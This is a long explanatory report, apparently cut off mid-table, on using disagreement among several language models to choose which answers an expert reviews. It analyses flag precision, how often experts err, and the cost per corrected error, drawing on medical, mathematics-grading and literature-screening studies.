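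On yes/no items, models that are wrong always give the same wrong answer, so adding models helps only if one of them gets the item right. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four language models whether each of 300 writing systems had each of ten features. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 items, or 5.7%. The formula gives 2.7% for four models with a 10% error rate, a correlation of 0.47 and q = 1, but the two percentages are comparable only if the four models' actual error rates were close to 10%.

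A large enough panel reduces shared errors, but the expert has to review more answers. In the Colombian study, all 15 models failed on only five of the 305 questions, so requiring all 15 to agree would have left at most 1.6% of the answers wrong without review. The most accurate model alone was wrong on 9.5%. But all 15 were right on only 95 questions, so at least 205 (67%) would have gone to the expert. A majority vote would have avoided the reviews, but the majority was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, more often than the best single model.

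## How often a disagreement leads to a correction

When models disagree, at least one is wrong, but the expert's review changes the finished list only if the answer that would otherwise have been on it is wrong. In the medical example, this was true of 11 of the 64 disputed questions, a flag precision (p) of 17%.

### Precision depends on the second model

The items that both models get wrong count equally towards both error rates, so the difference between the rates comes entirely from the items that only one model gets wrong: eA − eB = a − b. Combining this with d = a + b + w gives the flag precision when A's answers are released:

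p = 1/2 + (eA − eB + w) / (2d)

For two equally accurate models on yes/no items, p is exactly one half. With more answer options it is a little higher, because the released answer is always wrong on the items in w. If the second model is weaker, eA − eB is negative and p falls below one half. In the medical example, R1 made 24 errors and o1 pro made 68, so p = 1/2 + (24 − 68 + 2) / 128, or 17%.

The simplest case of two equal models is one model run twice. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge the results of database migrations. The model's verdict changed on 16.2% of repeated items, even at the setting meant to make its output as repeatable as possible. If the verdicts are yes or no, an expert who settles the disagreements should find the first run wrong about half the time, since neither run is better.

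*Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models* shows how much the choice of second model matters. It pairs R1 with four other models on about 600 questions from China's medical licensing examination. R1 answered 573 of 597 questions correctly and got 24 wrong. The remaining figures for each pair can be calculated from the published counts of agreed answers and of correct answers among them.

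| Second model | Disputed questions | R1's errors among them | Flag precision | R1's errors expected in a random sample of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40 | 11 | 28% | 1.6 |
| o3 mini | 131 | 5 | 4% | 5.3 |
| o1 pro | 132 | 3 | 2% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 148 | 12 | 8% | 6.0 |

These counts are approximate because the totals differ slightly between models (597 for R1, 600 for V3). Even so, V3 was clearly the most useful model to compare with R1. It comes from the same developer and repeated 13 of R1's 24 errors, but it was right on 93% of the questions, so it caused few false alarms. Using GPT-4o instead would have exposed one more error but required 108 more reviews. With o1 pro, the doctor would have done no better than by picking questions at random, and possibly worse, though the difference (3 errors against 5.3) could easily be chance.

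The most lopsided case comes from models that grade mathematics. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, the grader that came with the original problem set, decide whether answers to olympiad problems matched the reference answers. On GPT-5's answers to 4,181 problems, the graders disagreed 338 times. Two mathematicians examined 100 of those disagreements, set aside the ones caused by faulty problems or reference answers, and found Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4% of the rest. Flag precision would therefore be 96.4% for someone who had planned to release Omni-Judge's verdicts, but 3.6% for someone who had planned to release GPT-5 mini's.

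The answers to be released can also come from people. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, took four existing datasets in which people had labelled whether one text was factually consistent with another. A group of four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, relabelled 160 examples from each, and two of the researchers settled every disagreement without seeing whose label was whose. On paraphrases, the models disputed 22.5% of the labels, and 6.2% of all labels proved wrong, a flag precision of 28%. On dialogue replies, they disputed 34.4%, and 21.2% of all labels proved wrong, a precision of 62%. Each label has only two possible values, so w is zero. The models were therefore more accurate than the original labellers on the dialogue set, where precision was above one half.

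Nahum and colleagues also found that precision rose with the models' confidence. When the models were more than 95% confident in a different label, over two thirds of the original labels were wrong. An expert who doesn't have time to review every disagreement could start with the ones where the models are most confident.

### Disagreements that expose no error

Some disputes, unlike those considered so far, contain no wrong answer, because the two answers mean the same thing or because the question allows both. *Preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.3 in selected PET/CT clinical scenarios* reports a 94.9% appropriateness rating for both models' answers to patients' questions about PET/CT, a type of hospital scan. Yet nearly half of the 39 tasks showed discrepancies in wording, style or formatting. A rule that compares text literally would send such differences to the expert.

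Faulty questions cause disputes too. Of the 100 disputes that Ballon and colleagues' mathematicians examined, 11 came from wrong or incomplete reference answers and three from badly posed problems. One problem asked for all pairs of whole numbers that satisfy a certain condition, and the reference listed four pairs. GPT-5 gave a general rule that covers those four and others, such as 9 and 2. GPT-5 mini marked this wrong because it had instructions to treat the reference as correct, while Omni-Judge marked it right. These cases are hard to classify as model errors, but reviewing them is still worthwhile if someone then repairs the question.

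Rating scales may be the largest source of harmless disagreement. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) tested leading models on claims users had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking platform of which Jordanov is chief executive. In an earlier version of the study, five systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, rated each of 1,000 claims as true, mostly true, misleading or false. All five gave the same rating to only 328 claims.

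If exactly one label is right for each claim, at least one system was wrong on each of the 672 claims where the systems disagreed. But nobody had established the right labels, so we can't tell from the test which system was wrong, how many of the 328 unanimous verdicts were right, or what flag precision an expert would have found. On 329 claims the labels differed by at most one step, and careful human fact-checkers might well disagree over "true" and "mostly true". It is harder to attribute the disagreement to the scale on the 211 claims that one system called true and another called false.

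In August 2026 Jordanov and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, all with web search, and a five-point scale that briefly defined each label. The models were unanimous on 365 of 997 new claims. Their ratings differed by one step on another 400 and ranged from true to false on only 34. Because the models, claims, scale and access to search all changed at once, it's impossible to tell which change reduced the extreme splits.

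The models also used the scale differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose plain "true" or "false" for 83% of the claims, and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research did so for 43%. The two disagreed on 51% of claims, so an organisation using this pair would send about half its claims to an expert, probably in large part to decide how many caveats each one deserves. Treating neighbouring labels as a match would reduce the share of claims disputed across the whole panel from 63% to 23%, but it would also miss some errors of one step, which can't be counted without the correct labels.

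Harmless disagreements matter more when the models are good. They add to the items flagged for the expert but never to the corrections. If h is the share of all items on which the models differ although neither is wrong, flag precision becomes

p = (a + w) / (a + b + w + h)

The table uses invented numbers for two equally accurate models on yes/no items, with h fixed at 1%.

| Errors that only A makes (B makes as many) | Disputed items | Flag precision if h were 0 | Flag precision with h = 1% |
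|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 50% | 45% |
| 1% | 3% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.2% | 1.4% | 50% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 50% | 8% |

Harmless disagreements make up a small share of what the expert sees in the top row and five sixths in the bottom row. Whether real models follow this pattern depends on whether h shrinks along with their errors. Either way, some harmless disagreements are easy to remove by converting units and dates to one format before comparing answers, or by rewriting the questions that keep producing disputes.

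### The expert's break-even point

All the figures for errors left after review have so far assumed an expert who is never wrong. Let x be the expert error rate, the share of disputed items that the expert settles wrongly. Without review, A's answers are wrong on a share p of the disputed items. With review, the expert's are wrong on a share x. The reduction in errors, as a share of all items, is

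d × (p − x)

and the residual error rate is s + x × d. Review makes the list better only if x is smaller than p. If x is larger, the organisation pays an expert to add errors.

In the medical example, the doctor's review reduces R1's errors only if the doctor is wrong on fewer than 17% of the disputed questions. R1 makes 24 errors by itself. A doctor who is right on every disputed question brings that down to 13, one who is wrong on 10% of them leaves about 19, and one who is wrong on 25% leaves 29.

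The 17% limit is the one that matters, because anyone who has both models and knows that R1 is better could release R1's answers without paying a doctor. If o1 pro's answers were the ones to be released, the doctor could be wrong on up to 86% of the disputes and still improve the list. For Ballon and colleagues' graders, the corresponding limit is 3.6%, so mathematicians who misjudged one dispute in twenty would do worse than GPT-5 mini alone. The limit is much looser when the two models are equally accurate, since on yes/no items the expert only has to be right on more than half of the disputes.

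When precision is low, the main risk is that the expert overturns right answers. R1 was wrong on 11 of the disputed questions and right on 53. If a doctor corrects nine of the 11 but also replaces ten of the 53 right answers with wrong ones, the doctor has answered 52 of the 64 hard questions correctly (81%), but the list has one more error than before the review. For review to reduce errors, the share of right answers that the expert overturns must be less than p / (1 − p) times the share of wrong answers that the expert corrects, where p is the precision. For R1 that factor is 11/53, or about 0.21.

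### How often experts are wrong on hard items

An expert's overall accuracy is a poor guide to x because disputed items tend to be harder than the rest. The closest match to the review rule is *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), in which Cecil and Freedman collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases and divided them into short sections. Human annotators and GPT-5 checked the sections for factual errors. The researchers then sent 834 sections to medical experts and professional fact-checkers. They sent 95% of these sections because the annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

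When two medical experts checked the same section, they disagreed about whether it contained an error in 22 of 114 cases (19%). Two fact-checkers disagreed in 66 of 203 (33%). As with a pair of models, if each section has one right verdict, the pair's average error rate is at least half its disagreement rate, or about 10% for the medical experts and 16% for the fact-checkers. If the two people's errors were independent, the rates would be 11% and 20%, and higher still if experts tend to make the same mistakes.

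Even the medical experts' 81% agreement is weak evidence that their verdicts are reliable, because they marked an error in 89% of their verdicts on these sections, and two people marking errors at random at that rate would agree 80% of the time. The experts also said in 12% of their initial judgments that they needed more research to decide. However, some of the disagreement may come from slips, such as clicking the wrong button, and some from sections where the right verdict is debatable. If these error rates did carry over to the 64 disputed examination questions, a doctor who is wrong 11% of the time would improve on R1, but a fact-checker who is wrong 20% of the time would not.

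Physicians disagree on ordinary items too. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians graded five models' answers to clinical questions. Depending on the model, pairs of physicians agreed on 80% to 89% of the answers, so their average error rate was at least 5% to 10%. These answers weren't chosen for difficulty, so the rate on disputed items could well be higher.

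Sometimes an apparent expert error reflects a different understanding of the question. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, experts and DeepSeek-R1 both checked a chatbot's advice to patients, and R1 objected to some replies that the experts had accepted. One of these replies wrongly classed Tylenol with anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, but the experts saw no danger in it because the main concern before the procedure is blood thinners. The experts were wrong if the review was meant to record factual errors, but right if it was meant to record harmful advice. Clearer instructions would have settled this before the review began.

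Mathematics leaves less room for such differences, but experts still make many mistakes in it. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites an original estimate that 7% of the problems had a fatal ambiguity, a wrong answer or a fault in the program that checks answers. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before releasing corrected scores.

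The corrected set came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, six times the original estimate. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. Models scored higher across the board on the corrected set, but their ranking stayed much the same.

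The 42% figure should not be used as a value for x, because writing a new research problem with an answer that a program can check offers more chances for error than choosing between two existing answers. Two findings still apply, however. Vetting by specialists missed most of the faults, and the specialists' own estimate of the error rate was far too low. An organisation that asks its experts how often they are wrong on disputed items may also get an estimate that is too low. It can find a minimum for their average error rate by giving some of those items to two experts who work separately and halving the rate at which they disagree.

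### Showing the expert both answers

An expert who sees both models' answers and reasoning may do better than one who works without them, partly because the expert has fewer answers to choose from. One of the two models was right on 62 of the 64 disputed medical questions, so a doctor who guessed between their answers would be wrong about 52% of the time, compared with at least 75% when guessing among all the options. A doctor who knew that R1 was the stronger model could keep its answer every time and be wrong on 17% of the questions, which is the break-even rate. Replacing an R1 answer would then reduce errors on average if the doctor's answer was more likely to be right than R1's.

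The reasoning can also help, particularly if the expert can check it. In one dispute that Ballon and colleagues describe, the graders disagreed on whether a short formula equaled a long sum. The two mathematicians proved that it did, with help from a panel of five models. The panel included GPT-5, whose answer was under dispute. That would have been a serious weakness if the mathematicians had only asked for its opinion, but it matters less with a proof because they could verify each step.

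Medical advice rarely comes with a proof. In Cecil and Freedman's study, medical experts first judged each section on their own, then read comments from the annotators and GPT-5 and could revise their verdicts. Some who had seen no error, or had wanted more information, now marked one. The researchers warn that a convincing but incorrect comment could also lead experts to mark an error, and their results contain slight evidence of this. The medical experts supported 87% of the annotators' error reports, while fact-checkers, who had to look for published evidence, supported 75%. But the medical experts may have recognised errors that the fact-checkers couldn't, and both groups supported 90% of GPT-5's reports.

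Cecil and Freedman measured how verdicts changed, but had no independent set of right answers to check whether the changes made the experts more accurate. Nahum and colleagues hid both labels from their experts, and Akasukpe and colleagues' analysts worked without seeing the models' labels, so neither study can show whether seeing the answers helps. It is therefore plausible that showing experts both answers helps, but none of these studies measured the effect. A study could measure it by having experts record one verdict before seeing the models' answers and another afterwards. On disputed items whose right answer is already known, the two sets of verdicts would give two values of x, each of which could be compared with p.

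## What expert review costs and what working systems saved

An expert's time costs the same whether or not a review leads to a correction. With a flag precision of 17%, an organisation pays for about six reviews to find one wrong answer. It also pays for the models' answers to every item, and for an audit sample if the expert checks some agreed items too:

total cost = model calls on every item + (d × number of items × expert cost per disputed item) + audit

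Only the middle term pays for corrections. In a list of N items the expert settles d × N disputes and removes d × N × (p − x) errors, where p is the flag precision and x the expert error rate. Dividing the spending by the errors removed cancels d × N:

cost per corrected error = expert cost per disputed item / (p − x)

More disputes therefore raise the total cost of review but not the cost per correction, provided that the extra disputes are as likely to contain an error and take no longer to settle. The table gives the cost per correction as a number of reviews.

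| Flag precision (p) | Expert never wrong | Wrong on 5% | Wrong on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% (o1 pro's answers, checked against R1) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 50% (two equal models, yes/no items) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 17% (R1's answers, checked against o1 pro) | 5.8 | 8.2 | 13.9 |
| 8% (R1's answers, checked against GPT-4o) | 12.3 | 32 | review adds errors |

The first and third rows describe the same 64 reviews of American medical questions. A clinic that knows R1 is the better model should use the third row.

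Adding models tends to increase the number of reviews needed to remove each error. *Dealing with Hallucinations*, a personal web page, reports a test in which models sorted customer-support messages by topic and people settled the disagreements. Going from two models to three sent another 5.9% of messages to people and lowered the error rate from 3.7% to 2.2%, or about four extra reviews for each error removed. Adding the fourth and fifth models together required more than six extra reviews for each error removed.

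### What an hour of expert work costs

The most detailed prices come from OpenAI. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks that professionals in 44 occupations had done in their own jobs, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. On the 220 public tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a model's version of it. At the median wage for each occupation, that comes to $361 and $86. Checking therefore took about a quarter of the time of doing. (Another table in the paper gives averages of 9.5 hours and $398 for doing the same tasks, so these figures are approximate.)

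GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert, which works out to about $0.76 per task. But once an expert assesses every result and redoes the 61% of tasks on which graders did not prefer GPT-5's version, the work is only 1.18 times cheaper than having the expert do everything. With GPT-4o, whose work graders preferred only 12.5% of the time, the same procedure cost more than using the expert alone.

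This example applies the formula and these prices to an invented list of 1,000 tasks, each with one right answer. Running two models at $0.76 each per task costs $1,520. If they disagree on 10% of the tasks, expert review of those disputes costs $8,600, and auditing 50 agreed tasks adds $4,300. The total is $14,420, compared with $86,000 for reviewing everything. If p is 50% and x is 10%, reviewing the disputes removes 40 errors at $215 each, or about $360 each including the model calls and audit. The model calls would cost more than reviewing the disputes only if the models disagreed on less than about 1.8% of the tasks.

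Real prices are probably higher. The experts in *GDPval* had 14 years of experience on average, and Patwardhan and colleagues warn that median wages likely understate what such people earn. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses the same 220 tasks and also prices expert time at median wages, so it doesn't provide an independent check on pay. Its times for experts working with AI include setup, prompting, monitoring and waiting for output as well as review and correction, and the cost should cover all of these.

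The $86 is also the price of grading average professional work. The graders compared finished pieces of work, which is close to what an expert does when two models disagree, but the tasks weren't selected for disagreement between models. Tasks on which models disagree could take longer to review.

### Why hours fall less than items

Items that one model gets wrong tend to be harder for people too. The expert may also have to read two answers, each with its own reasoning, and may need a colleague's help.

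Suppose that an expert needs one minute for an agreed item and four for a disputed one, and that 100 of 1,000 items are disputed. These numbers are invented. Reviewing the whole list would take 900 + 400 = 1,300 minutes, and reviewing only the disputes takes 400. The expert sees 90% fewer items but saves only 69% of the time. If a disputed item takes g times as long as an agreed one,

share of hours saved = (1 − d) / (1 − d + g × d)

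A realistic value for g is harder to find. *QuanReview* (2026), which describes a tool for reconciling human and model annotations of measurements in text, hints that doubtful items are harder to judge. Five reviewers judged the same 78 pairs of annotations and agreed more often on the 13 that none of them had flagged as doubtful. But 13 pairs is a very small sample, and the reviewers agreed no better than chance on which pairs deserved a flag.

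*Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), a small study, points the other way. Human annotators reviewed 16 labels on which they had disagreed with a model. They saw the model's reasoning, spent about a minute on each label, mostly reading, and sided with the model all 16 times. The model may well have been right, but reviewers who accept any plausible explanation would be just as fast, and a higher x could cancel out the benefit of a lower cost per review.

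Screening scientific papers gives a better idea of ordinary working speed. Systematic reviewers have to read hundreds or thousands of abstracts to find the relevant studies. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) reports the time logged on this task for a review of research on eye gaze. One reviewer screened 1,131 abstracts in 1,176 minutes, or 1.04 minutes per abstract. A team of four trained assistants took 1.44 minutes per abstract, not counting about three hours of introduction and calibration.

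The researchers also ran GPT-5.4 twice on the same abstracts with the same instructions, and the runs disagreed on 94 (8.3%). Under the review rule, the reviewer would have read only those 94 and skipped the other 92%. Reading them would take 98 minutes at the average speed. If disputed abstracts take three times as long, which is a guess, reading them would take 293 minutes and the time saved would drop to 75%. Figalová and colleagues estimate that operating the model takes another 12 to 24 minutes of attention per run, so two runs would lower that saving to between 71% and 73%.

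Saving that time would have lost the review at least 13% of its evidence, because both runs rejected 40 of the 316 studies that people found eligible after reading the full text. The runs agreed on those 40, so no expert would have checked them. Running one model twice is a weak pairing, and here the second run would have caught only 15 of the 55 eligible studies that the first had missed.

### Three models labelling code

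Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus*, tested a version of the review rule on code in 277 programming languages. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Two models first labelled each snippet, and the third labelled it if they disagreed. People then reviewed the remaining disagreements and any two-to-one votes in which the models had low confidence. The reviewers could see each model's label and reasoning.

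The study had four levels of difficulty. The last column of the table combines the accuracy of the automatic and reviewed labels, weighting each by its share of items. It should match the published overall accuracy next to it.

| Level and task | Sent to people | Automatic labels right | Reviewed labels right | All right, as published | All right, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. JavaScript or not | 0% | 99.1% | none reviewed | 98.1% | 99.1% |
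| 2. Web development or not | 6.7% | 95.2% | 96.7% | 95.5% | 95.3% |
| 3. One of five categories | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 94.1% | 94.3% |
| 4. New category, named freely | 67.2% | 83.6% | 96.0% | 85.5% | 91.9% |

Level 3 is the clearest real example of the rule's limit. The reviewers got every disputed item right, so all the remaining error was in labels that nobody had reviewed. Those labels made up two thirds of the list and were wrong 8.5% of the time, so about 5.7% of all items were mislabeled. These percentages are uncertain because the published margins of error are 8.5 percentage points for the automatic labels and 6.2 for the reviewed ones.

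The level 3 figures also give a rough estimate of the review time needed to correct each error. The best single model, o1, was wrong on 14.3% of items. If o1 supplied the automatic labels, checking 33.3% of all items removed errors from about 8.6% of them, so about 26% of the checked labels were wrong. The developers who made the answer key needed about three minutes per label. At that speed, each corrected error took about 12 minutes of review, or more if disputed snippets took longer than average.

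The level 1 figures are inconsistent. People reviewed nothing, so the accuracy of the automatic labels and the overall accuracy should be the same, but one is 99.1% and the other 98.1%. The three models must have disagreed sometimes, because their individual scores differ (98.1%, 98.2% and 98.6%). Presumably a confident majority settled those cases, which would make the rule at this level a majority vote.

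The gap is larger at level 4, where the two parts imply that 8.1% of the final labels were wrong and the published total implies 14.5%. A weighting error of a point or two can't explain this, because the total would be right only if people had reviewed about 15% of the items instead of 67%. The remaining error rate at this level could therefore be anywhere between 8.1% and 14.5%, or outside that range if one of the parts is wrong.

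Yuan and colleagues report that the method cut annotation time by 100%, 92%, 66% and 32% at the four levels. These figures nearly match the shares of items that people did not review, and the researchers do not describe timing the reviews, so the figures are best read as items saved. If a disputed snippet takes twice as long to review as an agreed one, the method would save about 50% of the hours at level 3 and 20% at level 4.

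Some of the level 4 disputes were probably only about names, because the labels included both "hardware description" and "HDL programming" for much the same thing. An expert can settle such a question once for the whole list. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, for instance, ranked 30 labels by how much six models disagreed about them and had experts help revise the instructions for 12. A revised instruction applies to many items, so revising it can take much less expert work per error than settling the items one at a time.

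### Screening studies for literature reviews

When models screen literature, wrongly excluding a study is much worse than wrongly keeping one. Someone reading the full text will notice a study that doesn't belong, but probably nobody will look at an excluded study again.

*Multi-AI Model Triage in Literature Reviews Concentrates Human Review*, by Witkowski, Martin and colleagues at the British company Crystallise, tested the rule on 26,778 records from five medical reviews. It is an abstract for the ISPOR Europe conference in November 2026. Gpt-5-nano and two small open-weight models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, screened every record. The workflow kept or excluded a record automatically if all three models agreed and sent it to people otherwise. The researchers then compared the results with earlier human decisions.

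The models settled between 48% and 79% of the records, depending on the review. The abstract doesn't report reviewers' hours. If disputed records take twice as long to review as agreed ones, as in the invented example for level 3, the reviewers would save between 32% and 65% of their time.

The error rate varied much more across reviews than the share of records experts could skip. In the two reviews with well-specified criteria, the models decided 57% to 62% of the records without expert review, and at least 99% of the relevant studies were kept. In a review of rare infections, 6% of the automatic exclusions were wrong, or about 2% of all its records. In a review of genetic tests for cancer, 38% of the automatic exclusions were wrong, though the number of lost studies may have been small because most automatic decisions were to keep a record.

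In a separate test, a small model re-checked every record that gpt-5-nano had excluded. In some reviews it recovered 60% to 75% of the relevant studies that gpt-5-nano had missed, but in others it recovered only 5% to 26% because it usually repeated the same mistakes. These percentages are the error capture for wrong exclusions. The review topic alone could therefore change error capture this much, so a team that measured it on its last review could be badly wrong about its next one.

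One published result doesn't quite fit this summary. In the liver-disease review, the second model raised the share of relevant studies found from 96.3% to 98.9%, recovering 70% of the misses. In the cancer review, it raised the share from 94.1% to 97.3%, recovering 54%, which is too far outside both ranges for rounding to explain.

Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, applied the same three-model rule to six sets of abstracts, mostly with models from 2023 and 2024. All three models agreed on 4,422 of 5,473 abstracts (81%). Depending on the set, between 1% and 19% of the agreed decisions differed from the human ones, and the highest rate was in the smallest set, which had 132 abstracts.

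Their workflow requires start-up work that a count of disputed items leaves out. Before trusting the models, several people independently screen 10% to 20% of the abstracts, and if the models do badly on those, the team goes back to screening by hand. Suppose two people screen this first batch, one person settles the later disputes, and the models dispute 19% of the remaining abstracts. The team then does between 37 and 55 screenings per 100 abstracts. Guidelines recommend two screeners for every abstract, or 200 screenings per 100, so if every screening takes equally long, the workflow saves 72% to 81% of the screening time. A team that would otherwise have used one screener saves only 45% to 63%.

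Commercial claims about savings also depend on the choice of comparison. In *Defining Human-in-the-Loop in AI-Augmented Screening*, Betts, Pandey and colleagues report that a three-model system saved more than 90% of the time and cost. The system sent only four of 378 records to people, and a quality check found no relevant study among the exclusions. The abstract doesn't give the number of hours people worked or the time the quality check took. Two of the paper's four authors work for Pharmacoevidence, whose screening tool the study used.

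### Rating search suggestions

Search engines sometimes respond to a vague query by suggesting a few ways to narrow it. In *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, Tavakoli and Zamani (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Cohere's Command R+ and Mistral 7B rate 1,034 such suggestions from one to five. The workflow took the majority rating and sent a suggestion to people if the models' average confidence was low or their confidence levels differed widely. Because it measured disagreement in confidence, a suggestion could pass without review even if the models rated it differently.

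The workflow accepted 45% of the ratings automatically on one task and 24% to 30% on four others. People first had to rate a tenth of the items so that the researchers could set the thresholds, which lowers the overall saving to between 22% and 41%. These percentages again count items, not hours. For the human reviews, the study reused ratings that paid online workers had given years earlier.

In Tavakoli and Zamani's results for the first task, 239 of the 1,034 final ratings differ from the human ones. All 239 must be among the roughly 465 ratings that the workflow accepted automatically, since it replaced the others with the human ratings. About half of the accepted ratings were therefore different from the human ones, although Tavakoli and Zamani describe the quality on this task as comparable to full human annotation. The same calculation gives 53% to 71% for the other four tasks.

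The overall score doesn't show this because more than half of the final ratings were human ratings compared with themselves. However, 184 of the 239 differences were of a single point, and one person might easily give a suggestion four stars where another gives it five. An organisation that needs only rough ratings might accept that, but one that needs exact ratings would have saved 45% of the work by accepting labels that were wrong about half the time.

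A single model can also help choose what people review. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) had a model assess answers to questions about contracts, and they report that using it to sort answers for review saved time. The result doesn't transfer directly to the review rule, which relies on disagreement between several models instead of one model's judgment. The model was also a poor substitute for a lawyer. Its scores for relevance and completeness had a correlation with the lawyers' scores of only 0.37 on data from Robin AI, the company where most of the researchers worked, and 0.35 on a public set.

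## What changes as models improve

Better models make fewer mistakes, so they disagree less often and the expert has less to review. But each remaining disagreement may take more work to settle, and a larger share of the remaining mistakes may be ones that both models make.

### Three invented generations

Two models answer the same 10,000 items, and the organisation releases one model's answers with the expert's corrections. Each model errs on 10% of items in the oldest generation, 3% in the next and 1% in the newest. The share of one model's errors that the other repeats with the same wrong answer rises from 30% to 45% to 60%. This share is s / e, or one minus the error capture.

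To simplify the calculation, we assume that the models never give different wrong answers to the same item and that the expert is never wrong. We also assume that on 1% of items the models differ although neither is wrong. The cost of settling a disputed item rises from $50 to $100 to $200 as the models improve, because we assume the easy disputes disappear first.

For the 10% models, the shared error rate is 30% of 10%, or 3%. Each model also errs alone on another 7% of items, so

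d = 7% + 7% + 1% = 15%

The expert reviews 1,500 items and corrects 700 of them, for a flag precision of 47%. At $50 each, the reviews cost $75,000, or about $107 per corrected error. The same steps give the other two columns.

| | 10% models | 3% models | 1% models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that the other model repeats (assumed) | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Cost per disputed item (assumed) | $50 | $100 | $200 |
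| Disagreement rate (d) | 15% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Disputed items | 1,500 | 430 | 180 |
| Errors corrected | 700 | 165 | 40 |
| Flag precision (p) | 47% | 38% | 22% |
| Residual error rate | 3% | 1.35% | 0.6% |
| Agreed-item error rate (r) | 3.5% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Total cost of review | $75,000 | $43,000 | $36,000 |
| Cost per corrected error | $107 | $261 | $900 |

The finished list gets better and the total bill falls by about half, but each correction costs more than eight times as much because the price of a review quadruples and precision falls by a factor of about 2.1. Harmless disputes cause the entire fall in precision, which would otherwise be 50% in every generation. With the 1% models, 100 of the 180 disputed items contain no error. If the organisation could remove those 100 before review, the bill would drop to $16,000 and each correction would cost $400.

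The rising price of a review affects the total even more. If the price stayed at $50, the 1% models would need only $9,000 of expert time. The number of disputes falls by a factor of 8.3, so the total would exceed the original $75,000 only if the price per disputed item rose by more than that factor.

As models improve, the cost per correction rises faster with a less reliable expert, because review reduces errors only while the expert's error rate is below the share of flagged answers that are wrong. With an expert who is wrong on 10% of disputes, the net cost per correction would rise from $136 to $352 and then to $1,636.

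Whether $900 is too much depends on what an error costs. If each wrong answer in the finished list costs the organisation $500, review pays for itself with the 10% and 3% models but not with the 1% models. With the 1% models, the organisation would save money by releasing the answers without review and accepting 100 errors instead of 60.

### What the savings are measured against

As models improve, reviewing only the disagreements saves more compared with reviewing everything. The expert skips 85% of the items with the 10% models, 95.7% with the 3% models and 98.2% with the 1% models. If agreed items cost $50 to review in every generation, the savings are 85%, 92% and 93% of the cost of a full review. But this comparison doesn't require the finished list to meet a fixed level of accuracy, and the list has 300 errors in one case and 60 in another.

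Suppose instead that the list may contain at most 1% wrong answers. With the 10% models, settling every dispute leaves 3% of the answers wrong, so the expert must also find two thirds of the shared errors. Nothing distinguishes those errors from the other agreed answers, so on average the expert must review two thirds of the agreed items, chosen at random, which leaves 28% of the list unreviewed. With the 3% models, the expert must review about a quarter of the agreed items, which leaves 71% of the list unreviewed. The 1% models need no review at all, because they already meet the 1% limit.

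If the ceiling on wrong answers is fixed, savings grow as models improve, and they become large once the models' error rates are near the ceiling. Savings stay small while the ceiling is far below those rates. If only 0.1% of answers may be wrong, the expert can skip 3% of the list with models that err 10% of the time, and only 16% with models that err 1% of the time.

The result reverses if the standard is to remove 80% of the released model's errors. Disputed items contain 70%, 55% and 40% of those errors in the three generations, and random review of agreed items has to supply the rest. The share of the list that the expert can skip is

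(1 − d) × 20% / repeated share

which gives 57%, 43% and 33%. With the 1% models, the expert settles 180 disputes and corrects 40 errors, then has to review about 6,550 agreed items to find another 40. That is about 164 reviews per error, compared with 28 for the 10% models.

The claim that savings shrink is right if the standard is to remove a fixed share of the errors, but that standard becomes stricter as models improve. Removing 80% of the errors leaves 200 wrong answers with the 10% models and 20 with the 1% models. An organisation might still want this because it has promised a client that its review catches 80% of errors, or because it gives better models more consequential work, where each error does more harm. An organisation that only needs the list to be as accurate as before has no reason to keep reviewing thousands of agreed answers.

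### Holding the repeated share at 30%

If the models always repeat 30% of each other's errors and every other assumption stays the same, the rule leaves 3%, 0.9% and 0.3% of the answers wrong. Disputes make up 15%, 5.2% and 2.4% of the items. The total cost is $75,000, $52,000 and $48,000, or $107, $248 and $686 per correction. Precision still falls, from 47% to 40% to 29%.

Most of the earlier findings therefore still hold. As models improve, they disagree less often, expert review costs less in total, fewer errors remain, and each correction costs more. The table shows the one finding that no longer holds. Each percentage is the share of items that the expert skips after reviewing all the disputed items and as many agreed items as the standard requires.

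| Standard | Repeated share | 10% models | 3% models | 1% models |
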